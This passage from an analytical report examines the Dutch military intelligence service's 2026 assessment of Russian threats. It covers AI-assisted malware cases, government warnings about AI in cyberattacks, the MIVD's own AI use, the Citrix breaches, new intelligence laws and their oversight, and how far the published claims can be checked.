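|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Questions about satellites and radar, reported February 2024 | APT28 (GRU) | Strong on the use of AI; no known attack resulted |
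| Deception | No confirmed case against Dutch targets | None named | Weak in either direction, since text rarely reveals its author |
| Malware | LAMEHUG, reported July 2025 | APT28 (GRU) | Strong on the use of AI; moderate confidence about the actor |
| Malware | A wiper in Poland, December 2025 | Static Tundra or Sandworm | AI "probably" wrote most of it; experts disagree about the group |
| Malware | Software for collecting email, campaign from 2025 | LAUNDRY BEAR | Signs of AI-assisted coding |
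| Use of stolen data | No public Dutch case | None named | Hardly visible to outsiders |

These cases support the MIVD's statement that Russian actors can use AI to automate part of their attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that AI explains the high pace. None of the investigators measured how much time the hackers saved, and LAMEHUG had to wait for a remote server's response before it could act. Writing a wiper in an afternoon instead of a week would speed up the preparations, but the intruder at the large Polish heating plant had been in the network for months by then.

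### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 24 September 2026, five months after the annual report, the MIVD and six other Dutch organisations issued a much stronger statement, warning that AI is making cyberattacks larger, more complex and more numerous. AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026) lists the signatories: both intelligence services, the counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public prosecution service, the police and the central government's chief information officer.

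NCSC's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats* refers to "malicious actors" in general and does not name Russia or any other state. It says AI lowers the barrier for attackers, so more of them can take part. They use it mainly to automate, speed up or streamline existing techniques, and their attacks can become more advanced and stay hidden for longer.

The signatories also say that attackers don't need the most advanced models, because existing, easily accessible ones are good enough. LAMEHUG supports this, since it ran on a free model that was already several months old. This makes the MIVD's clause about Russia more believable, because Russian hackers don't need a leading domestic AI industry or access to the best American models. But it also means that AI gives Russia no particular advantage over other attackers.

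In September, the Dutch authorities were still presenting large-scale harm from AI-assisted attacks as something to prevent. Marc Kuipers, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, said in the NCSC announcement that the organisations did not want to wait until they saw the consequences on a large scale.

The police and prosecutors gave a more restrained assessment of cybercrime that month. They think AI does not fundamentally change cybercrime but can make it faster, larger and more effective, according to Blik op nieuws' *Politie en OM*. Their assessment mainly covers criminals, but they also say states can tell criminal groups whom to attack and supply them with money, servers or tools.

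The Russian hacking group LAUNDRY BEAR probably bought the cookie it used to get into the Dutch police account from criminals. If AI helps criminals steal more logins, Russian services will have more to choose from, even if they never use AI themselves.

The NCTV followed on 6 November with its yearly assessment, *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), which covers states and criminals from August 2025 to August 2026. In the subtitle, the NCTV writes that AI "accelerates, deepens and broadens" the threat (in translation). It finds that both states and criminals are becoming more capable and more active, while Dutch organisations' defences are improving more slowly.

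Attackers now demonstrably use AI in every phase of a cyberattack, according to Blik op nieuws' *NCTV* (2026). Nieuws.nl reported that until recently hackers used it mostly to select targets and write phishing emails, but they now also use it in carrying out attacks. The NCTV has noticed that both criminals and states increasingly use AI for malicious purposes. This goes beyond the MIVD's clause, which covered what Russian hackers can do but not whether they were doing it more often.

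Unlike the MIVD, the NCTV also gives a figure for how quickly attackers exploit software flaws. The time between a flaw's discovery and its first misuse has fallen from days to a few hours over the past few years, Blik op nieuws reports. The NCTV links this to AI, which helps attackers find and exploit flaws sooner. But the figure covers all attackers, and a decline over several years must have other causes too, since the AI models that can do this work well are recent.

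The NCTV summary discusses Russia mainly in connection with two operations, the campaign against Signal and WhatsApp accounts and the hacking of internet-connected cameras in the Netherlands. Russian state hackers used the cameras to gather information on military transport routes and the movement of equipment to Ukraine. The summary does not connect either operation to AI, although the NCTV's warning covers both Russia and AI.

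Kuipers said in November that AI lets even amateurs carry out a cyberattack, Blik op nieuws reports. A rise in AI-assisted attacks would therefore not be evidence of a Russian campaign. But if the increase that the NCTV has observed continues, the MIVD will have to devote more than one clause to AI in its next annual report, and it will be worth seeing whether it can name a Russian case.

### The MIVD's own use of AI

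The MIVD also uses AI for some of the same tasks. Members of D66, a liberal party, asked whether the service already worked with AI and how people kept control of it. In her June 2026 answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, the defence minister said the service used AI for pattern recognition, triage (deciding what to look at first), translation, document processing and faster searches of large amounts of data.

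These uses are unsurprising, because an intelligence service that intercepts communications in many languages collects far more than its staff can read. A Russian service could use AI in similar ways on stolen Dutch email.

The MIVD's own use of AI seems to be at an early stage. In April it wrote that it was setting up its "first internal AI applications" (in translation), based on a new catalogue of its data. It had centralised its data processing, which made the processing faster. It is also speeding up its adoption of the defence ministry's 2023–2027 strategy for data science and AI. It wants to be a technological leader together with the AIVD, but it publishes no figures showing how close it is.

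The minister said AI is always an aid and never replaces human judgement. She acknowledged that models become outdated, that their results can be biased or misread, and that staff need constant training. The MIVD therefore monitors and evaluates its models and invests in keeping its employees' knowledge up to date, according to the Tweede Kamer record. It also shares its experience with the rest of the defence organisation and international partners.

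The minister's assurance about human judgement is hardest to apply to triage. If a model ranks ten thousand intercepted messages and an analyst has time to read two hundred, the ranking in practice determines which 9,800 go unread. The analyst still judges every message they read, but a mistake in the ranking would be difficult to notice. She did not say how the service checks what its models leave out, or how often the models are wrong.

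The minister told the Tweede Kamer that the defence organisation is also developing ways to hinder opponents' AI systems, partly with research institutions. She called this "counter-AI" and considers it necessary to defend against hostile use of AI. She did not explain how it would work, but one could try to mislead a system with false data or cut off its access to the model it depends on. Cutting off access would have stopped LAMEHUG from obtaining its commands.

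The defence organisation gathers intelligence on the AI capabilities of states with offensive cyber programmes, including Russia, so that it can take countermeasures in time. The MIVD may therefore know much more about Russian hackers' use of AI than it disclosed in the report's six words on the subject.

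## Dutch weaknesses the report admits and the measures taken

The MIVD says that many Dutch central government bodies have inadequate cybersecurity. It bases this on the summer 2025 attacks on Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many employers use to let staff log in remotely. The criticism appears on page 27, far from the Russia chapter, and the MIVD does not blame Russia or any other country for the attacks.

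### How the prosecution service went offline

A NetScaler device sits between the internet and an organisation's internal network, so a hacker who controls it may be able to reach the systems behind it. The hackers used previously unknown flaws in these devices, and their victims included the Public Prosecution Service (Openbaar Ministerie). In mid-July 2025, after a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre, the service disconnected its systems from the internet. It began reconnecting them in stages in early August.

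The centre found that hackers had exploited one of the flaws since at least early May, weeks before Citrix released a fix, and had erased their traces. So even an organisation that installed the fix on the first day could already have had hackers in its network. The centre attributed the attacks to one or more skilled groups but did not name a country.

NetScaler is an edge device, and Chinese army hackers competed to find flaws in this kind of equipment. The MIVD expects more campaigns against such devices in 2026. This doesn't show who was behind the 2025 attacks, because criminals and other states also attack edge devices.

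The MIVD criticises what it saw when government bodies dealt with the attacks. It warns that responding to an attack can itself disrupt an organisation's work, and that repeated failures could damage public trust in the government. The first problem occurred at the prosecution service, which took itself offline. Being detected would have been almost enough for a hacker who wanted only to disrupt the service.

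The report does not identify the organisations that fell short or what they lacked. Members of the CDA asked the defence minister how the MIVD's plans to expose and disrupt cyber operations related to this finding. In her answer of June 2026, published by the Tweede Kamer, she pointed to the services' advice on Signal and to general guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre. She did not say what the government bodies would do to improve.

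Dutch organisations did better at the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. The MIVD counted strikingly few cyberattacks compared with earlier summits, and the organisations protecting the summit dealt with them in time. These organisations knew the date long in advance, though, while a ministry has to be ready for attacks every day.

### A duty to record what happened to a warning

The Cybersecurity Act (Cyberbeveiligingswet), in force since 15 August 2026, is the main legal measure against poor security. It puts the EU's NIS2 directive into Dutch law and requires "essential" and "important" organisations to protect their networks.

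When one of these organisations receives a targeted alert about a relevant flaw or threat, a decree under the act requires it to assess whether it needs to change its security measures and to record the outcome in writing. The defence minister explained in the Tweede Kamer record that the organisation does not have to follow the advice in the alert. The ministers responsible for each sector appoint supervisors, who can demand information, issue binding instructions and impose fines.

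D66 members asked how the government would prevent this duty from becoming paperwork that doesn't reduce any risk. The minister described the supervisors' powers but did not answer the question. Supervisors will at least be able to check the record to see whether an organisation considered a warning, although the organisation may still have made a bad decision and documented it well.

The duty should help most against attacks that use published flaws, such as LAUNDRY BEAR's later attacks on Zimbra users who had not installed the fix. It would not have stopped the first Citrix attacks, because nobody could have warned about the flaw before it was reported. Speed is another problem, now that attackers sometimes exploit a new flaw within hours.

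The EU directive also exempts public bodies that work mainly in defence, public security or law enforcement, including prosecution. Unless the Dutch rules go further than the directive, the duty does not apply to the best-known victim of the Citrix attacks.

### Phones and the rules for messaging

In 2025 the MIVD investigated more attacks on phones after receiving reports of them. It thinks attackers may be turning to phones because people are less aware of the risks and organisations often monitor phones less closely than computers and servers. Growing awareness may also explain part of the rise, since people who know about the danger report more attacks.

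Some attackers deceive the user, as in the Russian campaign against Signal and WhatsApp accounts. Others install spyware, which governments can buy commercially and can use to access many kinds of device. PVV members asked how much of a threat Pegasus and similar spyware posed to Dutch military personnel, but the minister declined to discuss specific threats.

The central government updated its rules for officials' digital behaviour in October 2025. Officials may use messaging apps only for informal contact. The Tweede Kamer record gives the slogan as *app met beleid, maar niet over beleid* ("message with discretion, but not about policy"). The advice is also part of a mandatory digital security course for all central government officials.

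If officials follow the rule, a hacker who takes over an account will find little of value there. The hacker can still pose as the official and deceive colleagues, and the rule does not protect against spyware that reads everything on the phone. D66 members also asked whether the government had a common procedure for reporting a compromised account and limiting the damage. The minister described the rules and the training but mentioned no such procedure.

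### Powers against drones

Reports of drones near Dutch bases and airports raised the question of whether guards could act against them. According to the minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer record, commanders have detection equipment, and a law on the use of force by military guards lets defence staff act against drones that may threaten the sites or vehicles they protect. A temporary policy framework helps the police, the military police and defence staff judge which response is proportionate. The government is extending it to 1 July 2027.

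These powers address reconnaissance or sabotage by drone at military sites. Guards who bring down a drone may also give investigators something to examine, which they have rarely had. But the powers don't cover civilian airports or power stations, where someone else has to respond before the drone leaves. The minister gave no figures on how often anyone had stopped a drone, so it is hard to tell how well the powers work.

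### What the espionage law can reach

Since May 2025 it has been a crime in the Netherlands to harm Dutch interests by working for a foreign government, even without passing on state secrets. The MIVD mentions the change only in its China chapter, which says China can involve any part of its society in intelligence work. The law matters at least as much for Russia's hired helpers, such as the teenagers who mapped Wi-Fi networks in The Hague.

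Dutch police can arrest a helper in the Netherlands, but not the person in Russia who gives the orders. Low-level agents who didn't know they were working for a foreign state may also be difficult to convict. Prosecutors need evidence they can use in court, and a secret service may be reluctant to provide it if that would expose a source. The threat of eight years in prison also deters only people who have heard of the law, and many 17-year-olds on Telegram probably haven't.

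### Faster hacking and longer storage under the Temporary Act

The services' powers to detect hostile operations come mainly from the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017. Under that act, a committee called the TIB checks in advance whether the services may lawfully use their most intrusive powers, and its decisions are binding. A second body, the CTIVD, checks during and after the services' own operations whether they obey the law.

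The Temporary Act took effect on 1 July 2024. For investigations into countries with an offensive cyber programme, it moves some of the checks from before an operation to during it. CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* describes the changes:

- The head of a service can approve the exploration of a computer system, a preliminary step to hacking it, without asking the TIB.
- A service can add a target's new device or account to an existing permission to hack or tap.
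- It can extend the period for which it uses a bulk dataset, a large collection of data that mostly concerns people it is not investigating.

The CTIVD oversees all three and can make binding decisions about them. The second change is useful for pursuing Russian hackers, who often switch servers. If a service needed new approval for each switch, the hackers could move again before the approval arrived.

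The act also makes it easier to intercept traffic on internet cables. The MIVD reports good experiences with this and with using bulk datasets for longer. The act was intended to make the services faster, but the MIVD could not use all of it for fifteen months because the CTIVD lacked suitable premises for its new oversight work. The CTIVD was ready on 1 October 2025.

That delay also makes the act hard to evaluate. In December 2025 the responsible ministers sent parliament a first assessment, with the findings of both overseers attached (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The ministers could not yet say conclusively whether the act had achieved its aim. D66 members asked what the government's optimism was based on, since they could not find it in the overseers' findings, according to a document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publication site. Another Tweede Kamer document shows that the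 services and the overseers have also disagreed about the automated analysis of intercepted bulk data.

The Temporary Act's faster procedures apply only to cyber investigations, so it is useful against state hackers such as LAUNDRY BEAR but much less useful against an arsonist hired on Telegram or a spy with a diplomatic passport. The Act lapses on 1 July 2028.

### A separate regime for Russia and China

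The government wants to replace the 2017 intelligence act by that date. The draft of the new act, the Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten (Wbnv), would treat countries that pose a heightened and persistent threat, such as Russia and China, differently from other targets. *Nieuwe spionagewet*, an explainer by the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag, calls the Wbnv the "new spying law", but the Wbnv is separate from the espionage law of 2025.

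| | 2017 act | Temporary Act | Draft act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | All investigations | Mainly countries with an offensive cyber programme | A separate regime for persistent opponents, and an ordinary one for other targets |
| Approval | The TIB reviews the most intrusive powers in advance | Some advance checks replaced by checks during the operation | One approval could cover almost all powers against an opponent for a year |
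| Oversight | TIB in advance, CTIVD during and afterwards | The same, with binding CTIVD decisions on some matters | One new body, with binding decisions in a limited number of situations |

Some powers would still need separate review, including large-scale interception, taking DNA and entering homes, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe wet geeft inlichtingendiensten veel meer ruimte*. Banks and online platforms would have to give data to the intelligence services. The MIVD could pass raw data to the armed forces. In a large-scale conflict, ministers could use emergency powers with parliament's approval.

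The separate regime could apply to Russian sabotage networks and spies as well as hackers, so it would cover more of the Russian threats the MIVD describes than the Temporary Act does. The provisions for the armed forces are meant for a possible war between Russia and NATO. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that the MIVD must be able to update the forces at any minute of the day during a military operation.

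### The services' case

The government argues that the 2017 act is organised around the services' methods and should be organised around threats instead. The minister says Russia and China use many parts of the state and society at once, while Dutch law requires the services to justify each method separately. She argues that because these countries regularly act as opponents of the Netherlands, it is easier to show that using a power against them is necessary and proportionate. She also says that fixed checks in advance are poorly suited to operations that keep changing.

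Rowin Jansen, who teaches national security law at Radboud University, agrees that the law needs updating. He told EenVandaag that both technology and the behaviour of Russia and China have changed greatly since 2017.

The weak point in the government's case is the lack of public examples. According to Nieuws.nl's *Yeşilgöz*, the minister said that the law must change if the services keep acting too late, but her written answers to parliament describe no operation that failed because of delay. The services discovered LAUNDRY BEAR and the teenagers in The Hague before the Temporary Act was fully usable. Those successes don't show what the services missed, and they may be unable to describe a missed case without revealing how they work.

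The legal gap is clearer for cooperation with companies. In February 2025 the CTIVD told parliament that the services had no adequate legal basis for regularly exchanging cybersecurity data with private partners, and that some of this cooperation was therefore unlawful. The ministers disagreed, but the services promised policy rules, and the new act would provide an explicit basis. Companies see many attacks first, so settling the legal basis could help the services even if parliament rejected the more controversial parts of the bill.

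### The objections

Both current overseers call the bill "not in balance" (in translation), according to Nieuws.nl's *Kritiek toezichthouders op nieuwe wet inlichtingendiensten* (2026). They are concerned about bulk data, AI, weaker oversight and the breadth of the emergency powers. If the services get more powers, they want oversight to increase too. Their criticism carries particular weight because they have seen secret operations that other critics have not. They accept some changes, and have worked out a plan to merge into a single body.

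Bert Hubert, a former AIVD employee and former overseer, is harsher. *De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet* (Hubert, 2026) argues that the bill falls far short of the oversight that the European Court of Human Rights requires, and that amending a few articles would not fix it. Hubert accepts that a democracy needs secret services, but thinks that collecting too much data endangers a future democracy even under the best oversight. A member of parliament raised a similar concern in a Tweede Kamer debate, saying that people may trust today's services, but the safeguards also have to work under a government they trust less.

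The court's case law requires independent approval before bulk interception begins, and the draft keeps a separate review for that. Hubert's objection is therefore probably strongest for the other powers and for what happens to data after the services collect it.

Hubert also told EenVandaag that 98% of requests to hack or tap are already approved, so he thinks the bill is mainly about reducing paperwork and letting investigations run longer. This suggests that the TIB rarely blocks an operation, but the figure doesn't measure how long requests take to prepare or how many the services never submit because they expect a refusal.

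Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe inlichtingenwet onder vuur om massa-surveillance* reported in October 2026 that two privacy groups, Privacy First and Bits of Freedom, fear mass surveillance and experiments with AI. Privacy First also objects that the services could collect data about someone's sex life when this is "unavoidable" (in translation), a term it considers poorly explained. Hubert points out that the bill itself uses the term "automation", and only the explanatory notes make clear that this includes AI.

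The minister promises "robust" oversight. She wants everything the services do to be open to checks, while still letting her act quickly. The new body's ability to provide such oversight will depend partly on its staff and premises, as the slow start of the Temporary Act showed.

The public consultation opened on 28 August 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (2026). In October the bill was still a draft. The government has to consider the responses, obtain the Council of State's advice and win a majority in both houses of parliament. If it has not finished by 1 July 2028 and parliament does not extend the Temporary Act, the services will again have to investigate Russian hackers under the 2017 rules.

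## How far the assessment can be checked

Outsiders cannot inspect the intelligence behind the MIVD's annual report, and asking for documents rarely helps. In 2025 the MIVD ruled on 38 requests to see its files, mostly from people asking what it held on them, and released at least one document in seven of those cases. But some of the report's claims about Russia concern events that companies, courts or other governments have also examined.

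### What an outsider can see

The table sorts the MIVD's main claims about Russia by the kind of support that is publicly visible.

| Visible support | Claims it covers | Example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published technical evidence | Russian hackers break into Western email systems and chat accounts | The code that LAUNDRY BEAR hid in emails to Zimbra users | Who directs the group |
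| A court or another state | Russia hires low-level agents for sabotage and uses chemical weapons in Ukraine | The Polish verdict on the Wrocław arsonist | Who gave the order, and whether the states share sources |
| The MIVD's word | Russia could be ready for a regional conflict within a year, is keeping open the option of more sabotage, and attacks fast partly because of AI | The one-year estimate, whose assumptions the minister declined to disclose | Most of the reasoning |

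Technical evidence is better at showing how an attack worked than who was behind it. Any skilled analyst can analyse the code in LAUNDRY BEAR's emails, but the link to Russia rests on the judgement of Microsoft and the agencies that signed the joint advisory, which presumably know more than they published.

A criminal trial is a tougher test, because the defence can challenge the evidence and the court can acquit. But a trial mainly tests what the defendant did, and the people higher up the chain are rarely in court. Many cases also haven't reached trial, and a charge or an arrest is weaker support than a verdict. In their joint publication of February 2026, for example, the AIVD and MIVD mention a Belarusian whom Poland charged over a fire at a Warsaw DIY shop, and seven people whom Estonia arrested over damage to the cars of its interior minister and a journalist.

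The AIVD and MIVD attribute these cases to media reports. The cases therefore add no Dutch evidence, and newspaper coverage of them does not count as a second source. However, the services say they established themselves that test parcels were sent from the Netherlands.

A claim that rests on the MIVD's word may still be correct. There is also an innocent reason why the most alarming claims have the least visible support. A hack leaves files on the victim's computer, while only a few people in Moscow would know about a plan to attack NATO. Even so, the public can check the theft of a police address list much better than the risk of war.

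Russia's denial that it runs any such campaign settles little, because a guilty government and an innocent one would both issue it.

### Three Dutch publications on the same threat

The joint publication of February 2026, *Tussen vrede en oorlog*, and the annual reports that the two services released that April agree on the main points, including that Russia sees the conflict as existential and that the Netherlands is among the potential targets.

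The agreement between the AIVD and MIVD annual reports provides little independent confirmation, because the two services investigate the Russian threat together. The AIVD report describes Russian cyberattacks in almost the same words as the MIVD report, including the clause on AI, and presents the growth in Russian capabilities as a finding of both services.

The differences are more informative, and the most important one concerns sabotage in the Netherlands:

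- The joint publication reports that the services detected preparations for sabotage there.
- The MIVD's Russia chapter reports no physical incidents there and doesn't mention the preparations.
- The AIVD reports that the services detected no "acute successful" Russian cyber sabotage there in 2025 (in translation), while Russia carried out several such attacks and attempts in other EU countries.

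All three statements can be true, because preparing an attack is different from carrying one out, and the words "acute" and "successful" don't rule out failed attempts or hackers who are still waiting. But the joint publication doesn't give the number of preparations the services found, and someone who read only the MIVD's report would think the country had faced less hostile activity than it did.

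Elsewhere in the report, in a passage about its own data processing, the MIVD writes that in 2025 the Netherlands was "increasingly often" (in translation) the target of espionage, sabotage and influence in the grey zone. An increase in sabotage is hard to reconcile with a year in which no physical incidents took place. The MIVD may be counting failed attempts, or sabotage by countries other than Russia, but it doesn't explain.

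The AIVD is more pessimistic than the MIVD about Russian behaviour. It says Russia became steadily more aggressive, brazen and provocative towards European countries in 2025, as it had in 2024. The MIVD uses similar words only for 2024. The AIVD also says Russia's economic problems from the war proved manageable in 2025, whereas the MIVD leaves open whether Russia can afford its military plans in the long run. These statements about the economy cover different periods, but they give different impressions of how much strain Russia is under.

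The MIVD says the teenagers who mapped Wi-Fi networks in The Hague did so for a self-declared hacktivist group, while the AIVD calls the client a Russian state-backed hacker group. The MIVD also says the Russian army uses stolen information in "various" ways, where the AIVD says "new" ways (both in translation). The services worked together on both subjects, so these differences probably come from drafting rather than evidence. They are a good reason not to read too much into a single word in either report.

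The AIVD gives some of the detail on AI that the MIVD leaves out, but only about attackers in general. It says automation lets them search systematically for weak spots and attack several targets at once, and that AI greatly speeds up the development of new tools. Like the MIVD, it gives no Russian example.

### Whether other European services confirm it

Latvia's military intelligence service, MIDD, reaches the same main conclusion about its own country. Its threat assessment and annual report for 2025, *Apdraudējuma novērtējums un gada darbības pārskats 2025*, calls Russia the most important source of threats to Latvia, now and for the foreseeable future. The report has separate sections on sabotage, on recruitment methods and the groups most at risk, and on the dangers of travelling to Russia and Belarus. Latvia borders both countries, so it has more reason than the Netherlands to worry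 about travellers. Estonia's Internal Security Service shares this concern.

The Danish Defence Intelligence Service expects Russia to become more willing to step up hybrid attacks, while the MIVD reports only a tentative rise in preparations for sabotage. All these services agree that Russia is running hostile operations in Europe and will continue to do so.

This agreement is stronger evidence if each service reached its conclusions independently, but outsiders can hardly tell whether they did. The defence minister told the Tweede Kamer that European services have long worked together closely and effectively, but that the details are secret. The cooperation is also growing. In 2025 the AIVD more than doubled the number of intelligence contributions it made to the EU's Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity, which informs the European Commission and the EU's diplomatic service, among others.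 When services share this much, several countries' assessments can rely on the same source and appear to confirm each other independently.

Many agencies signed the advisory on LAUNDRY BEAR's Zimbra campaign, but some may have only read and endorsed what others had found. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of signatures how many agencies reached the findings independently.

Disagreement is a better sign than agreement that intelligence services reason independently. The Danish and Dutch timelines for a Russian threat to NATO differ, so the analysts evidently reached their conclusions separately, even if they had read some of the same intelligence. Services can also judge more independently when each country has its own incident to investigate. Denmark and the Netherlands may have shared information about Z-Pentest, but each had a hacked water system of its own to examine.

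Some publications that appear to confirm the MIVD's assessment only repeat it. Two days after the MIVD's report came out, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Killing, Spying, Poisoning* (2026) retold it in much harsher language. It also said that Russia stays below the threshold of open war to deny the West formal grounds for responding in kind, a reason the MIVD does not give. Ukraine has its own intelligence on Russia, but retelling the Dutch report adds no evidence for the assessment.

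### What the services expected in February 2022

The biggest recent test of the services' judgement about Russia came before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In July 2026, two Dutch news organisations published conflicting accounts of how well the services had performed.

The newspaper *de Volkskrant* spoke to 19 intelligence officers and senior officials who had been involved. NL Times' summary of the interviews, *Dutch intelligence services did not see Russian invasion of Ukraine coming* (2026), reports that both the AIVD and the MIVD thought an invasion unlikely until the last minute. The services relied largely on a "unique source" in the Russian security apparatus, close to Putin, who had given them valuable intelligence for years. According to their intelligence, Russia had massed troops to put pressure on the West in negotiations, and Putin would lose that leverage if he attacked.

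On 22 February 2022 the directors of both services told Prime Minister Mark Rutte and other top officials that they expected no invasion, according to *Dutch intelligence dismissed US warnings before Russia invaded* (Quell, 2026). Russia invaded two days later. The Americans had been warning of an attack for months, but the Dutch were sceptical because of false American claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The Dutch embassy in Kyiv was less sceptical and had been preparing for a possible invasion since late November 2021, when it received reports of 120,000 combat-ready Russian troops at the border.

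The news site NU.nl gave a different version less than two weeks after *de Volkskrant*. According to NL Times' *Dutch spy agencies were split on whether Putin would invade Ukraine* (2026), NU.nl reported that the MIVD expected Putin to invade Ukraine, the AIVD did not, and the government followed the AIVD. Most experts at the foreign ministry agreed with the MIVD. Rob Bauer, the Dutch admiral who then chaired NATO's Military Committee, also rejected the AIVD's conclusion.

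| | *De Volkskrant* | NU.nl |
|---|---|---|
| AIVD's view | Invasion unlikely | No invasion |
| MIVD's view | Invasion unlikely | Invasion expected |
| Apparent basis | Interviews with 19 people involved, and a reply on behalf of both services | Apparently an interview with the defence expert Ko Colijn |

*De Volkskrant*'s account is better supported. Besides conducting interviews, the newspaper put its findings to both services. An AIVD officer, speaking anonymously for both, confirmed that they had called an invasion "unlikely" because of the source. However, the AIVD would have little reason to volunteer that the MIVD had been right.

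The two accounts may be compatible. The services had put their Russia experts in one shared unit, and NU.nl reports persistent tensions there. MIVD analysts in that unit may have expected an invasion while their director presented the joint conclusion to Rutte. This is a guess, but it would explain why people close to events remember them differently.

On either account, the Dutch knew about the troops at the border but misjudged what Putin intended to do with them. In the 2026 assessment, the alarming one-year estimate concerns Russia's capacity, while the reassuring statements concern its intentions. The services now call a limited attack on NATO "unlikely" (in translation), as they did the invasion. Their record therefore gives more reason to doubt the reassuring statements than the one-year estimate.

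Missing one invasion may also have made the services too pessimistic, since their analysts would probably rather raise a false alarm than miss another. One failure, however large, is not enough evidence to show whether their forecasts are now biased in either direction.

The American and British forecast was based on physical evidence as well as a view of Putin's thinking. According to NL Times, the turning point came when American intelligence, partly using satellite images, noticed unusually large supplies of blood plasma and field hospitals near the Ukrainian border. An exercise would not normally need them. Preparations for an attack on a NATO country would probably leave similar traces, which several governments could look for independently. They could not check a claim from a single source close to Putin in the same way, however good the source.

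### What the MIVD gains from alarm

The MIVD has an interest in how dangerous Russia looks because it is expanding and wants a new intelligence law. Its new office complex, due in mid-2031, is intended partly to make room for more staff. Reesink calls Russia the largest threat to peace in Europe on the same page of the annual report where he writes that the 2017 intelligence act needs revising.

The defence ministry, to which the MIVD belongs, has a similar interest. When members of parliament asked what the one-year estimate meant for defence planning, the minister said it showed how important it was to get the Dutch armed forces ready faster, according to the Tweede Kamer record. She also said the government was investing heavily in defence, and therefore in the MIVD.

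The AIVD's director-general, Simone Smit, used even stronger language when her service's report came out. The Kyiv Post quoted her as saying that "there has never been a threat picture like now" in the 80 years that the AIVD and its predecessors had existed. Those years include almost the whole Cold War, when the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and an army in the middle of Germany. Smit was speaking of pressure from several directions at once, so she may have meant that the threats are more varied, not that any one of them is worse. No public measure exists for comparing today's threats with those of the Cold War.

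None of this makes the assessment wrong, since an agency can benefit from public worry about a threat that is real. The events of 2022 also count against the view that the Dutch services habitually exaggerate, because the AIVD, and probably the MIVD too, underestimated the threat of war. Some of those involved told *de Volkskrant* that the Netherlands therefore lost its one small chance to help prevent the war. They argue that Putin might have held back if Europe and the United States had jointly threatened extreme reprisals.

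In response to suspicions of self-interest, the minister said the MIVD releases this kind of information to make people more aware of threats and so make society more resilient. The AIVD (2026) gave the same purpose for the joint publication in a note asking the interior minister to approve sending it to parliament, and described the text as a product of the services' independent work. The request for approval does not show that any minister influenced the content.

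Raising awareness is a legitimate aim, but it does not guarantee balance, because a writer who wants readers to be more alert has little reason to discuss at length what is going well.

Confidential oversight offers more protection, but it has limits. Parliament's intelligence committee can ask questions behind closed doors, but the public has to trust its judgment of the answers. The CTIVD checks whether the services obey the law, but a service can act lawfully and still draw the wrong conclusion from a trusted source.

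The services' own admissions are the best evidence against deliberate exaggeration. The MIVD states its doubts about the dip in sabotage and the origin of the drones, and it publishes figures that put its warnings in proportion. In 2025 it registered 480 reports and signals of possible threats to the armed forces, ranging from suspicious behaviour near military sites to worries about extremists. After checking them, it investigated only 51 further. If the MIVD mainly wanted to frighten people, it could have left out the second figure.

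The AIVD and MIVD are similarly cautious in their joint publication. They criticise news coverage that does not distinguish sabotage plans from actual sabotage, and say their intelligence is far from sufficient to attribute every incident to Russia.

The MIVD still decides what to publish. Its annual report omits perhaps its most reassuring judgement, made in February, that a limited Russian attack was unlikely for now.
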